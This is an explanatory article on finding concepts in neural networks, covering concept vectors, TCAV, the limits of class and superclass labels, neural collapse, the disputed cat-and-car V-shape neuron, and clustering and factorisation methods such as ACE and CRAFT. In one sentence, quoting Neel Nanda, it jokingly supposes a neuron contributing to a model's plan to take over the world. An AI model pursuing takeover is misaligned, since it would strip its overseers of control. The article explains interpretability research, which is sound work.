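# Finding concepts in neural networks beyond class and superclass labels

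## What does it mean to explain a network by its classes and superclasses?

Concept-based interpretability research studies a neural network's internal activity to explain what the network does in terms of properties people have words for, such as "striped", "facing left" or "animal". The simplest studies use a list of properties that every classifier already has, made up of the categories into which it sorts its inputs (classes) and the broader groups above them (superclasses). For example, a study of an image classifier might look for where "cat" and "truck" show up inside the network, and then "animal" and "vehicle". Other methods start without such a list and search the activity for recurring patterns.

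### From a photograph to a vector

A small classifier might sort photographs into the classes horse, zebra, car and truck. Each of its layers computes a list of numbers from the previous layer's list, and the last layer gives each class a score, called a logit. The classifier picks the class with the highest logit. A layer's list for one input is called an activation, and each position in the list belongs to one neuron. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of neurons, but the layer in this example has three. It might give (1.2, 3.1, 1.8) for a zebra in grass and (0.9, 0.8, 1.1) for a red car. Each activation is a vector, a point in a three-dimensional space, and one can ask whether directions in that space mean anything.

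A concept here is a property that inputs can share and that the network may represent. Researchers define it more or less strictly. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, counts any interpretable high-level property, such as wearing a hat, being a taxi or being yellow. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, require that the property can be described in natural language, and note that it need not be one of the output labels. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, define a concept more strictly as a category that groups inputs, and they work only with inputs that already have category labels. These labels make measurement easier, but they also determine in advance which concepts the study can find.

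A network would be easiest to explain if each neuron stood for one concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, gives the example of a "blue" neuron in a language model. Its value would be high at the word "blue" and near zero elsewhere, and changing it would push the model's output towards or away from blue things. Many neurons are instead polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. *DUNE* (2026) gives the example of a unit in an image model that fires for dogs, violins and oceans. A LessWrong forum post, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, cites a rough count for GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. The later model GPT-4 wrote short explanations of about 307,000 of GPT-2's neurons, but the explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203. Some of the failures may be due to GPT-4 rather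 than the neurons. Haider and colleagues instead listed the 30% of GPT-2's neurons that respond most strongly to each class in a dataset. The lists for positive and negative film reviews overlapped by more than 60%, compared with about 30% for two random lists of that size. But a neuron that tracks film vocabulary would appear on both lists despite having one clear meaning, so the figure probably overstates how polysemantic the neurons are.

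The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. Suppose two neurons must represent three concepts, A, B and C, whose directions are 120 degrees apart. An input with only A, at strength 1, reads as 1 along A and −0.5 along each of the others, and setting negative values to zero removes the error. But if A and B occur together, each reads as only 0.5, so the scheme works well when concepts rarely coincide. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, call these errors "interference" and credit the hypothesis to experiments with toy networks by Elhage and colleagues in 2022. Klindt, O’Neill and colleagues (2026), in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, see ample evidence for it in neural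 networks generally. Polysemantic neurons do not prove the hypothesis, however. Shi and colleagues point out that two concepts can have directions at right angles, and so not interfere, yet one neuron can respond to both because those directions run diagonally to the neurons' axes.

### How labelled examples yield a concept vector

Whichever cause applies, it makes sense to look for a direction rather than a neuron. A concept vector is a direction in activation space that represents a concept, and the linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that such directions exist.

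Suppose that a researcher wants the vector for "striped" in the four-category classifier. The researcher collects photographs of striped things (shirts, awnings, fences) and a comparison set of other photographs, runs both sets through the network, and records the activations at one layer. The simplest recipe then subtracts one average from the other:

$$v = \text{mean}(z^{+}) - \text{mean}(z^{-})$$

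Here $z^{+}$ stands for the activations of the striped photographs and $z^{-}$ for those of the other photographs. If the average of $z^{+}$ is (1, 3, 2) and the average of $z^{-}$ is (1, 1, 1), the difference is (0, 2, 1), or about (0, 0.89, 0.45) after scaling to length one. This vector for "striped" gives the first neuron no weight and the second neuron twice as much weight as the third.

The other common method trains a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label from activations $z$. A linear probe has weights $v$ and an offset $b$, trained so that $v \cdot z + b$ is positive for the striped photographs and negative for the others. The concept vector is $v$, which is perpendicular to the flat boundary between the two sets. The two methods can give different concept vectors because a probe uses any difference that helps separate the examples, even one that has little to do with stripes.

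Probes began as a tool for studying classes. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced them in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) and found that linear probes separate the output classes increasingly well at deeper layers. They attributed this to the last layer, which needs linearly separable classes. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) then replaced the output classes with any concept that a user could illustrate with examples, and called the result a concept activation vector (CAV).

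*FastCAV* (2025) follows Kim and colleagues in holding that if a probe separates the two sets poorly, the network has not sufficiently learned the concept, though the network may also have learned it in a form that no straight boundary picks out. An accurate probe is harder to interpret, as *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) shows. They trained a probe for a concept such as "horse" on ResNet50, a standard image classifier, and collected the photographs without horses that the probe mistook for horse photographs. They then trained a second probe with those mistakes as its positive examples. Across 148 concepts, these second probes, trained without any photographs of the concept, detected it with an average accuracy of 74%, against 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The vectors of the two kinds of probe had an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means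 the same direction), compared with only 0.44 for the vectors for "sink" and "toilet". So much of what the "horse" probe detects is probably whatever tends to accompany horses. An accurate probe shows that activations carry information that goes with the label, but not that the network uses the concept.

### TCAV

Kim and colleagues wanted to know about use. Their method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), measures whether a small step along a concept vector raises the logit of a given class. Write $f_l(x)$ for the activation of input $x$ at layer $l$, $h_{l,k}$ for the part of the network that turns this activation into the logit of class $k$, and $v_C$ for the unit-length vector of concept $C$. The sensitivity of class $k$ to the concept, for one input, is the slope of the logit in the direction of the vector:

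$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C$$

The TCAV score is the share of the class's inputs for which that slope is positive. If $N$ inputs carry the label $k$, and the slope is positive for $N^{+}$ of them, the score is

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{N^{+}}{N}$$

In the toy classifier, suppose that the slopes of the zebra logit for one zebra photograph are 1.0, 0.5 and −0.2 along the three neurons. Multiplying each slope by the matching entry of the "striped" direction, (0, 0.89, 0.45), and adding the results gives about 0.36. The sum is positive, so a small step in the "striped" direction raises the zebra logit for this photograph. Another zebra photograph might have slopes of 0.8, −0.3 and 0.1, which give a sum of about −0.22. The score is the fraction of zebra photographs with a positive sum, so if 85 out of 100 have one, the score is 0.85.

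The score ignores the size of the slope, so a concept with a weak but consistent effect can score as high as one with a strong effect. The score also depends on the layer. If the logits are weighted sums of the chosen layer's activation, the slopes are the same for every photograph, so the score must be 0 or 1.

Any two sets of images produce a vector, even two random sets. Kim and colleagues therefore retrained each vector, typically 500 times, against different random photographs, and kept a concept only if its scores differed significantly from 0.5. This removed a spurious high score for "dotted" in zebras at one layer. On two widely used image classifiers, GoogleNet and Inception V3, the remaining scores linked red to fire engines and stripes to zebras. They also linked "female" to aprons, although neither network had been trained to predict gender. But any flaw in a vector also affects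 its TCAV score. If the vector for "striped" partly represents "outdoors", the score partly measures "outdoors" too.

### Classes as ready-made concepts

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV in a case where they knew the right answer. They printed right and wrong captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained several networks on sets with different error rates. They then measured each network's accuracy on photographs without captions to see how far it relied on the picture. Although TCAV was promoted as not being limited to the output labels, they used classes for this test, building one kind of vector from the images of each class and another from the captions. The TCAV scores closely tracked the networks' actual reliance.

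A class concept is defined by one of the model's output labels, and a superclass concept is defined by a group of them. An analysis is class-anchored if it uses only these two kinds of concept, which means its concepts are therefore fixed in advance. The CIFAR-100 dataset includes both kinds. According to Krizhevsky, one of its three creators, it has 100 classes with 600 small colour photographs each, and 20 superclasses of five classes each. Every photograph has a fine label for its class and a coarse label for its superclass. A photograph of an otter, for example, is also labelled as an aquatic mammal, as are those of beavers, dolphins, seals and whales. Some classes are grouped for convenience. Buses and trains are in "vehicles 1", while streetcars and tractors are in "vehicles 2". Mushrooms are grouped with fruit and vegetables, though Krizhevsky concedes that they are not really either.

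The appeal of classes and superclasses is largely practical. Collecting examples for "striped" takes someone an afternoon, and labelling a whole dataset with many such concepts takes far longer. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, identify this effort as a main obstacle to methods that need concept labels. Class labels come with the dataset, and superclass labels need only a table that maps each class to its group. *Classify Images with Conceptor Network* (2015) represented "flowers" without such a table, as the logical OR of orchids, poppies, roses, sunflowers and tulips.

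Classes also supply a known right answer. A classifier with good accuracy must separate its classes somewhere, so a method that cannot find them has failed. Superclasses are a more interesting test because a network can learn them without being trained on them. *Stiffness* (2019) examined a network trained only on the 100 fine labels of CIFAR-100 and measured how far a training step on one image also helps with another. Images from the same superclass helped each other noticeably more than images in general did, though less than images of the same class. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (2023) merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five, trained a network on the merged labels, and then clustered its activations to guess the original ten. A linear probe trained on those guesses did about as well on the test set as one trained on the true labels. The network had therefore kept distinctions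 that were absent from its training labels, which the experimenters could check against the original labels.

Such checks are easy to repeat at every layer. *HCL-FF* (2026) proposes a training method that gives early layers coarse targets and later layers finer ones, and it plots each layer's accuracy on three levels of superclass. Its superclasses came from clustering the classes inside an already trained classifier, so even the hierarchy required no human judgement. A language model's outputs can also serve as labels, because they are tokens (words or pieces of words). *Decoder-as-a-Probe* uses the model's output vectors for words such as "yellow" and "metallic" as a "free, labeled dictionary" of concept directions. None of this helps to check for a property such as pose, which CIFAR-100 does not label.

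### What "unsupervised" and "abstract" can mean

Methods that don't start from ready-made concepts are usually called "unsupervised", which can mean two things. In the weaker sense, nobody supplied concept labels. Sinha and Zhang use the word this way for networks that learn their own concepts while learning to classify, and they acknowledge that the class labels still act as weak supervision. Concepts learned this way may well follow the class boundaries, because the classes helped to shape them. In the stronger sense, the search uses no class labels either, only activations. Unsupervised concept discovery searches for concept vectors in this way, though the network under study may itself have learned from class labels. Someone then has to work out what each discovered vector stands for, and *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) notes that this takes manual inspection when labels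 are missing.

The word "abstract" is used in conflicting senses. In a taxonomy it means more general, so "animal" is more abstract than "dog", and a superclass is by definition more abstract than its classes. Kim and colleagues use the word more loosely. They call objects more abstract than colours, and report that probes for objects improve in higher layers while probes for colours do well in all layers. *HCL-FF* nearly reverses the taxonomic sense, because it says that early layers are forced into "high-level abstraction" too soon when they must tell all the fine classes apart.

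A concept can also be abstract because it belongs to no particular object. Pose is an example in images, since a horse and a truck can both face left. Tone is an example in text, since a complaint and a recipe can both be sarcastic. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) use "abstract" in this sense in *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm*, where they report that neurons in their add-on network become more abstract with depth. Their examples run from eggnog, through a group of things that fasten or link (chains, padlocks, hooks), to images with water in the background, whatever is in the foreground. Water in the background is plainly visible, and it is no more general than "animal" in any taxonomy. The evidence that neurons become more abstract with depth comes from inspecting examples, and the training used about 300 coarse category labels.

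Deception is abstract in a stronger sense, because it need not be visible in the input. A lie and an honest mistake can consist of the same words and differ only in what the speaker knew and intended. The concept types that Lee and colleagues list for computer vision can all be seen in the image. They include objects, parts, materials, textures, colours, scene attributes and image qualities such as contrast.

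## What do classes and superclasses leave out?

A class-anchored analysis can miss a concept for two reasons. The concept may not show up in the class averages, or it may show up there in a pattern that matches no class or superclass. Some linear algebra shows when the first happens.

### How many directions the labels can reach

Take one layer's activations for a dataset with $K$ classes. Write $z_i$ for the activation of input $i$, $\mu_{c(i)}$ for the mean activation of that input's class, and $\mu$ for the mean over the whole dataset. The difference between an activation and the overall mean splits into two pieces:

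$$z_i - \mu = (z_i - \mu_{c(i)}) + (\mu_{c(i)} - \mu)$$

The first piece is the difference between the input and the average member of its class, and the second is the difference between that class and the dataset. Within each class the first piece averages to zero, so the cross terms cancel when one squares and averages. The total variance, summed over neurons, is then a within-class part plus a between-class part:

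$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \lVert z_i-\mu\rVert^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \lVert z_i-\mu_{c(i)}\rVert^2 + \sum_c p_c\,\lVert \mu_c-\mu\rVert^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of inputs and $p_c$ is the share of them in class $c$.

A difference-of-means vector for a class depends only on the class means. The $K$ class means sum to zero when measured from $\mu$ and weighted by $p_c$, so they span at most $K-1$ dimensions. For the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, that limit is 99. The last hidden layer of a standard ResNet50 has 2,048 neurons, so at least 1,949 dimensions would lie outside the span of the difference-of-means vectors.

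Superclasses add no directions outside the space spanned by the differences between class means. The mean for "vehicle" is a weighted average of the means for car, bus and truck, so the difference between two superclass means is also a combination of class means. In CIFAR-100, that space has 99 dimensions, and the 20 superclasses pick out directions within it. The same is true of any other way of grouping the classes, so a study that reports results for classes and then for superclasses is examining the same space twice.

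Linear discriminant analysis, a classical way to build a linear classifier, obeys the same limit. It multiplies the difference between two means by the inverse of a matrix $\Sigma_W$, which describes how activations vary around their class means, pooled over all classes:

$$w = \Sigma_W^{-1}(\mu_a-\mu_b)$$

The same matrix multiplies every difference between class means, so the resulting vectors still span at most $K-1$ dimensions, although they may span a different subspace. For superclasses, the pooled matrix changes because the difference between cars and trucks now counts as variation within "vehicle". But this extra variation lies along differences between class means, so it adds no new direction.

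The limit is only approximate for other probes. Logistic regression, a common choice, fits its weights to individual examples, and hard-to-classify examples affect them most. If the hard-to-classify trucks mostly face left, the "truck" vector will partly encode that pose. A probe trained separately for "vehicle" can also point slightly outside the space that the class probes span. The limit also means little when there are more classes than neurons, as in most language models if every output word counts as a class.

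### A pose that no class mean contains

Suppose a layer has four neurons and the dataset has four classes: cat, dog, car and truck. In each class, half of the photographs show the animal or vehicle facing left, half show it facing right, and nothing else varies.

| Class | Activation, facing left | Activation, facing right | Class mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (2, 1, 0, 3) | (2, 1, 0, −3) | (2, 1, 0, 0) |
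| Dog | (2, −1, 0, 3) | (2, −1, 0, −3) | (2, −1, 0, 0) |
| Car | (−2, 0, 1, 3) | (−2, 0, 1, −3) | (−2, 0, 1, 0) |
| Truck | (−2, 0, −1, 3) | (−2, 0, −1, −3) | (−2, 0, −1, 0) |

The fourth neuron tracks pose perfectly, yet it averages to zero in every class. Cat minus dog gives (0, 2, 0, 0), car minus truck gives (0, 0, 2, 0), and animals minus vehicles gives (4, 0, 0, 0). Four classes allow only these three directions, and none of them involves the fourth neuron. The between-class variance is 5 and the within-class variance, which comes from pose, is 9, so the analysis misses 9/14 of the total variance, or about 64%. A researcher with pose labels could find the pose direction the same way, by subtracting the right-facing mean from the left-facing one, which gives (0, 0, 0, 6).

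The reverse problem arises when one pose is more common in one class than in the others. If 90% of the trucks face left while the other classes stay evenly split, the truck mean becomes (−2, 0, −1, 2.4), and truck minus car becomes (0, 0, −2, 2.4). This "truck rather than car" vector gives more weight to pose than to the third neuron, which separates trucks from cars. A car facing left scores 5.2 along it and a truck facing right scores −5.2, so the vector ranks that car as more truck-like than that truck. A trained probe would avoid this mistake because the third neuron separates the two classes without error. If that neuron were noisy, the probe would gain accuracy by also using pose.

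OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* reports a classifier that distinguished woks from frying pans partly by the food around them. Noodles made the network more likely to answer "wok", and adding them to the corner of an image fooled it 45% of the time. A "wok" vector built from ordinary photographs of woks would probably represent noodles too. To separate the two, a researcher needs images of woks without noodles and noodles without woks, which class labels can't pick out.

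### What goes missing in practice

Class means lose subtypes in the same way they lose pose. If a dataset puts sports cars and vans in one class, the class mean is their average, and the difference between them is entirely within-class. Attributes that occur in many classes, such as being red, wet, or broken, are also lost if they are equally common in all of them. If they are more common in some, they shift the class means, but only together with everything else those classes share. A vector for "vehicle" may represent wheels, metal, or the road in the background, and the labels don't determine which.

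*Thinking in Silico*, a podcast summary from The Cognitive Revolution, describes work at the interpretability company Goodfire that looks for small groups of directions in a vision model's activations without using labels. One animation shows a walking wolf beside the model's activations, which move within one such group in step with the animal. In a similar group for rabbits, ears and faces occupy different places. This variation falls within a single class, so a vector for "wolf" or "rabbit" would average it away. An animation is only an illustration, and it doesn't show how much within-class variation is organised so neatly.

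Ke, Tsutsui and colleagues (2025) studied a related question quantitatively in *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning*. They asked whether a network called CVCL had learned to recognise things that nobody had named. Vong and colleagues had trained CVCL on about 600,000 frames from a head-mounted camera worn by one child between the ages of 6 and 25 months, paired with 37,500 transcribed utterances addressed to the child. CVCL learned to match pictures with speech, so it has no output classes in the usual sense, and the words in that speech serve as its label list.

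To find out, they ran photographs through CVCL and recorded how strongly each neuron responded to each photograph. They then used CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions from the internet, to score how well each of 30,427 words matched each photograph, and found the word whose scores best fitted each neuron's responses. The list included many words, such as "rug", that never occurred in the transcripts.

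A label obtained this way is weak evidence, because every neuron gets some word whether or not one fits. Even a copy of CVCL with random weights had neurons labelled with about 28% of the 200 object classes in the test set, compared with just under 50% for the trained network. So Ke and colleagues also tested the labels. For a word such as "rug", they took the neuron that matched it best, showed the network four photographs, one of which contained a rug, and chose the photograph that activated the neuron most. Choosing this way was correct 76.8% of the time for words that were absent from the transcripts and 79.5% for words that were present, compared with 25% for guessing. CVCL's own method, which compares each picture with the word directly, was correct 36.2% of the time for words in the transcripts.

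Another network, trained on the same child's video without any speech, did about as well on both groups of words (78.0% and 77.5%), which is a strong reason to think the concepts came from the pictures rather than the names. The accuracy is probably somewhat inflated, because Ke and colleagues used the same collection of photographs to label the neurons and to test them. With CVCL, the method could also handle at most 31 classes at once, because it needs a matching neuron for every class. The concepts it found beyond the child's vocabulary were still objects, such as a rug, that a longer list of classes would include. The study therefore shows that a list can be too short, but it gives little evidence about concepts that would never be on one, such as a pose or a V shape.

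### The case for classes: neural collapse

The best argument for class concepts is that within-class variance almost disappears in some networks. Papyan, Han and Donoho reported this in 2020 and called it neural collapse. They trained standard image classifiers on seven datasets and continued long after the networks had stopped making mistakes on their training images. In the last hidden layer, the activations of each class gathered more and more tightly around the class mean. The class means also spread out until every pair was equally far apart. With K classes, the cosine similarity between any two means, after subtracting the overall mean, was $-1/(K-1)$, or $-1/3$ for four classes.

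If the collapse were complete, all cat photographs would produce the same activation whichever way the cat faced. The within-class variance would be zero, the $K-1$ directions would contain all the variation, and a class-anchored analysis of that layer would miss nothing. This makes sense for a layer used only to pick a class. But if all pairs of class means are equally far apart, cats are as far from dogs as from trucks, so the geometry gives no reason to group cats with dogs, and the superclasses would exist only in the researcher's labels.

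Collapse is rarely complete, and the result applies only to the last hidden layer, on the training images, after long training with classes of equal size. Earlier layers still have to represent whatever the network uses to reach its decision, so a concept that has disappeared by the last layer may have contributed to that decision earlier. The result doesn't cover language models, because the same words can continue in several ways, so their training error never reaches zero. It also doesn't cover CVCL, which was not trained to sort images into classes.

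Variation within a class can have structure even when it becomes small. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, for example, the original CIFAR-10 classes remained distinguishable after they were merged. Small variation is easy to overlook in a plot of the whole layer, but a probe can scale it up.

### The cat and car neuron

The most debated example of a concept that isn't a class is a single neuron in InceptionV1, the image classifier also known as GoogleNet. *Zoom In* (2020), by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues, described it as a textbook polysemantic neuron. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* repeats the original description, in which the neuron responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. These seemed unrelated, and the neuron became a standard example of superposition.

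Six years later Cammarata, by then at Goodfire, took this claim back in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published on 15 October 2026 that he calls a "working hypothesis". He argues that the field had misread its main evidence, and he now thinks the neuron detects a V shape. A cat's face narrows towards the chin, and the front of a car seen at an angle comes to a similar point.

Other inputs fit the same pattern. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* lists fox faces and V-shaped flames among the inputs that activate the neuron. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and reports that round shapes inhibit it. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, a dobermann's face and a snail's shell do not activate it. The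 flames and the pool table are the most informative of these examples, because a neuron that had merely merged cats with cars would not be expected to respond to either.

Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October. According to HeadTopics, a news aggregator and so not the best authority on the wording, the revision clarifies that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as the feature they share. This is a weaker claim than saying the neuron detects only V shapes, since a pure V detector would respond as strongly to a pool table as to an equally pointed cat. If cats and cars get an extra response, the neuron carries some information about those classes too. The cat legs in the 2020 description are also hard to explain as a V shape, although a pair of splayed legs might pass for one.

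Either way, class labels describe this neuron badly. V shapes are more common in photographs of cats and cars than of most other things, so they shift the class means and show up in the $K-1$ directions. But no label fits them, because no class contains both cats and cars, and the usual superclasses put cats with animals and cars with vehicles. Using only those labels, researchers can only describe the neuron as responding to a mixture. Cammarata recommends describing a neuron without using groups of nouns, and he counts more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. If he is right, some of what researchers called polysemanticity came from the words they used to describe neurons.

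Given enough freedom, one can find something in common between almost any two things, so a proposed meaning for a neuron needs to predict its responses to new inputs, including inputs that should not activate it. For example, round shapes inhibit this neuron, which counts against the idea that it responds to pairs of bright discs, such as a cat's eyes and a car's headlights. In 2020, that might have seemed a good explanation.

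### Are most neurons like this?

Cammarata thinks the V-shape neuron is typical. In his account, apparently unrelated responses mostly come from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron learns one thing and then extends to related ones. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then extended to "diy", and from there to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw it respond only to "iy" and "do it yourself" would call the neuron polysemantic.

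He also disputes the 2020 example of superposition, a circuit in InceptionV1 where a car detector seemed to spread its signal over unrelated dog neurons. If superposition were the right explanation, some later neuron would have to recover the car signal from that combination of neurons, and he says none does.

The last layer of InceptionV1 was the messiest, and Cammarata and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in it. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture but the same size and training data, and he now judges 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the small versions a single neuron responds to many kinds of car, while the large ones have separate neurons for particular cars. Regardless of how the dispute over superposition is settled, this matters for class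 labels, because larger networks draw more distinctions inside a class and a single vector for "car" averages more of them away.

His figures for language models have attracted the most attention. The rough count for GPT-2 mentioned earlier came from a project he started at OpenAI, which in 2023 found only 1.7% of the neurons interpretable. Using newer AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times. He has also studied Qwen3-32B, a more recent open model from Alibaba, by looking at each neuron's two poles, the positive and negative ends of its range. His preliminary estimate is that about 90% of these poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

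The 1.7% figure from 2023 used a numerical threshold, while the new figures of 70% and 90% depend on someone judging whether a neuron's activations amount to one thing, so they aren't directly comparable. Cammarata concedes that the new figures change with where one draws the line. For instance, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. Counting those responses makes the neuron look broader, but whether they give it a second meaning is a matter of taste.

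Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects to this looseness. IBTimes UK quotes him as calling the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and reports that several of Cammarata's examples still look polysemantic to him. He also argues in Hindustan Times that knowing part of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee knowing all of it. In his deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects could contribute to a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Even if every neuron had a clear meaning, a list of those meanings would leave out any concept that exists only as a combination of neurons.

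Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 10 November 2026), answers the first objection better than the second. The team, which included Cammarata, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through only a few of its many modules, called experts. They first switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the experts on every pass, which raised the model's prediction error (its loss) by only 2.9%. Weak activations therefore matter little to the output, at least on average, which gives the team a reason, missing from the essay, to concentrate on strong ones.

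They then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron and tested whether the descriptions were predictive. Given only a description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In a harder test, they removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values guessed from its description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens. However, random text is easy to tell apart from passages that activate a neuron. The description "ships" would pass the random-text test for the Titanic neuron, and only passages about other ships would show that it is too broad.

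The companion paper also makes a more modest claim than the essay's title. Tigges and colleagues write that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic". They find that most neurons have a single role or one that clearly dominates, and that the rest have a few roles that their methods can tell apart.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study carried out in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, found something similar by looking at how neurons affect a model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, is active both for a password-cracking tool and for the fourth Gospel. It pushes the output towards "John" in both of these seemingly unrelated cases, as the tool is called John the Ripper. An existing automated description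 of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John.

All these figures depend on the text the researchers used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a LessWrong reply to both Goodfire publications, testingthewaters (2026) points out that one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate problematic behaviour in situations nobody has met. A neuron with one clear meaning in ordinary text could have another that appears only in unusual text, much as the V shape was hard to see for anyone who looked only at cats and cars.

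## How can concepts be found by clustering or factorising activations?

One way to find concepts without a list of classes is to study neurons one at a time, as Cammarata does. An older approach takes the activations from many inputs and either clusters them or factorises them into components that recur in different mixtures. Most of this work is on image classifiers, and most of the methods still use classes, either to choose the images or to decide which discovered concepts matter.

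### Clustering pieces of photographs

To use TCAV, someone has to think of a concept and collect examples of it. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) automates that step with a method called ACE. ACE starts from photographs of a single class, such as police vans, and cuts each one into segments of roughly uniform colour and texture. It uses three resolutions (15, 50 and 80 segments), so that the largest segments can hold whole objects and the smallest can hold textures. ACE then resizes each segment, pads it with grey, runs it through the network by itself and records its activation at a late layer. Segments that look alike to a person, such as two tyres, usually have activations that lie close together.

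ACE sorts these activations into 25 groups by k-means clustering, which repeatedly assigns each activation to the nearest group centre and then moves each centre to the average of its members. ACE keeps the 40 segments nearest to each centre and drops any group whose segments come from only a few photographs, since such a group may show one particular lawn rather than anything typical of police vans. It uses each remaining group as examples of one concept to compute a concept vector and a TCAV score for the class.

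Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to Inception V3 and 100 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The tyres and the police logo mattered for predicting police vans, but the asphalt did not. The most important concept for predicting basketball was the players' jerseys, not the ball, and the researchers found jerseys in 48 of the 50 training photographs they inspected. Someone choosing concepts by hand might well have tested the ball and overlooked the jerseys.

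The groups also made sense to people. Thirty participants picked the odd one out from sets of six images. They were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for concepts that people had labelled. To check that the concepts mattered to the network, the team pasted segments from a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network still assigned more than 80% of these collages to the right class.

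ACE sometimes returned near-duplicate concepts. It once found wavy, calm and shiny ocean as three separate concepts with similarly high scores. Ghorbani and colleagues leave open whether the network distinguishes them or the clustering split a single concept. Researchers still use ACE. In 2025, for example, *FastCAV* tested its faster way of computing concept vectors by using it in ACE.

### Replacing groups with sums

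K-means has to put each segment in exactly one group, even if the segment shows both grass and a tyre. Matrix factorisation lets a segment contain several concepts in different amounts. Suppose the activations of $n$ inputs form the rows of a matrix $A$, with one column per neuron. A factorisation approximates $A$ as the product of two smaller matrices:

$$A \approx UV$$

Each row of $V$ is a concept vector. The rows form a dictionary, a set of vectors whose weighted sums approximate the activations. Each row of $U$ lists how much of each concept one input contains. The aim is to minimise the sum of squared errors, $\lVert A-UV\rVert^2$.

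*Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur and colleagues, 2024) follows earlier work by Thomas Fel and others in describing several familiar methods as ways to solve this problem under different constraints. K-means requires each row of $U$ to have a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Principal component analysis (PCA) requires the rows of $V$ to have length one and be at right angles to each other. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows no negative numbers in $U$ or $V$.

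Four inputs to a layer with three neurons are enough to show the difference:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0&2\\0&3&0\\2&3&2\\4&0&4\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&3\\2&3\\4&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The first and fourth inputs contain only the concept (1, 0, 1), at strengths 2 and 4. The second contains only (0, 1, 0), at strength 3, and the third contains both. The results below come from using each method to find two concepts, without subtracting the mean before PCA.

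| Method | Concept vectors | How it represents the third input |
|---|---|---|
| K-means | (3, 0, 3) and (1, 3, 1) | As a member of the second group |
| PCA | (0.68, 0.25, 0.68) and (−0.18, 0.97, −0.18) | 3.50 of the first plus 2.18 of the second |
| NMF | (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0) | 2 of the first plus 3 of the second |

K-means groups the third input with the second, and the centre of that group, (1, 3, 1), matches neither concept. A third group would not help, because the best solutions would then either give the third input its own group, as if the combination were a separate concept, or separate the first input from the fourth, even though those two differ only in strength.

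PCA reproduces all four rows exactly, but its first vector blends the two concepts. PCA describes the first input as 2.74 times one vector minus 0.72 times the other, and it is hard to picture a negative amount of a concept in a photograph. NMF can only add concepts together, and here it recovers the original ones. It does so partly because some inputs contain only one concept. Data without such inputs often allow more than one factorisation. NMF also needs activations that are never negative, such as those from layers that set negative values to zero.

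### CRAFT

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) builds a full explanation method on NMF. It replaces ACE's grey-padded segments, which look unlike anything in the training data, with rectangular crops. It also selects photographs by the network's prediction rather than the correct label, because photographs the network wrongly classifies as chainsaws also help explain its "chainsaw" predictions.

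For that class, NMF returned concepts that look like the engine, the saw blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. CRAFT can also explain a single mistake. A ResNet50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel, and the two most influential concepts were dirt and ski trousers, which people often wear to clear snow.

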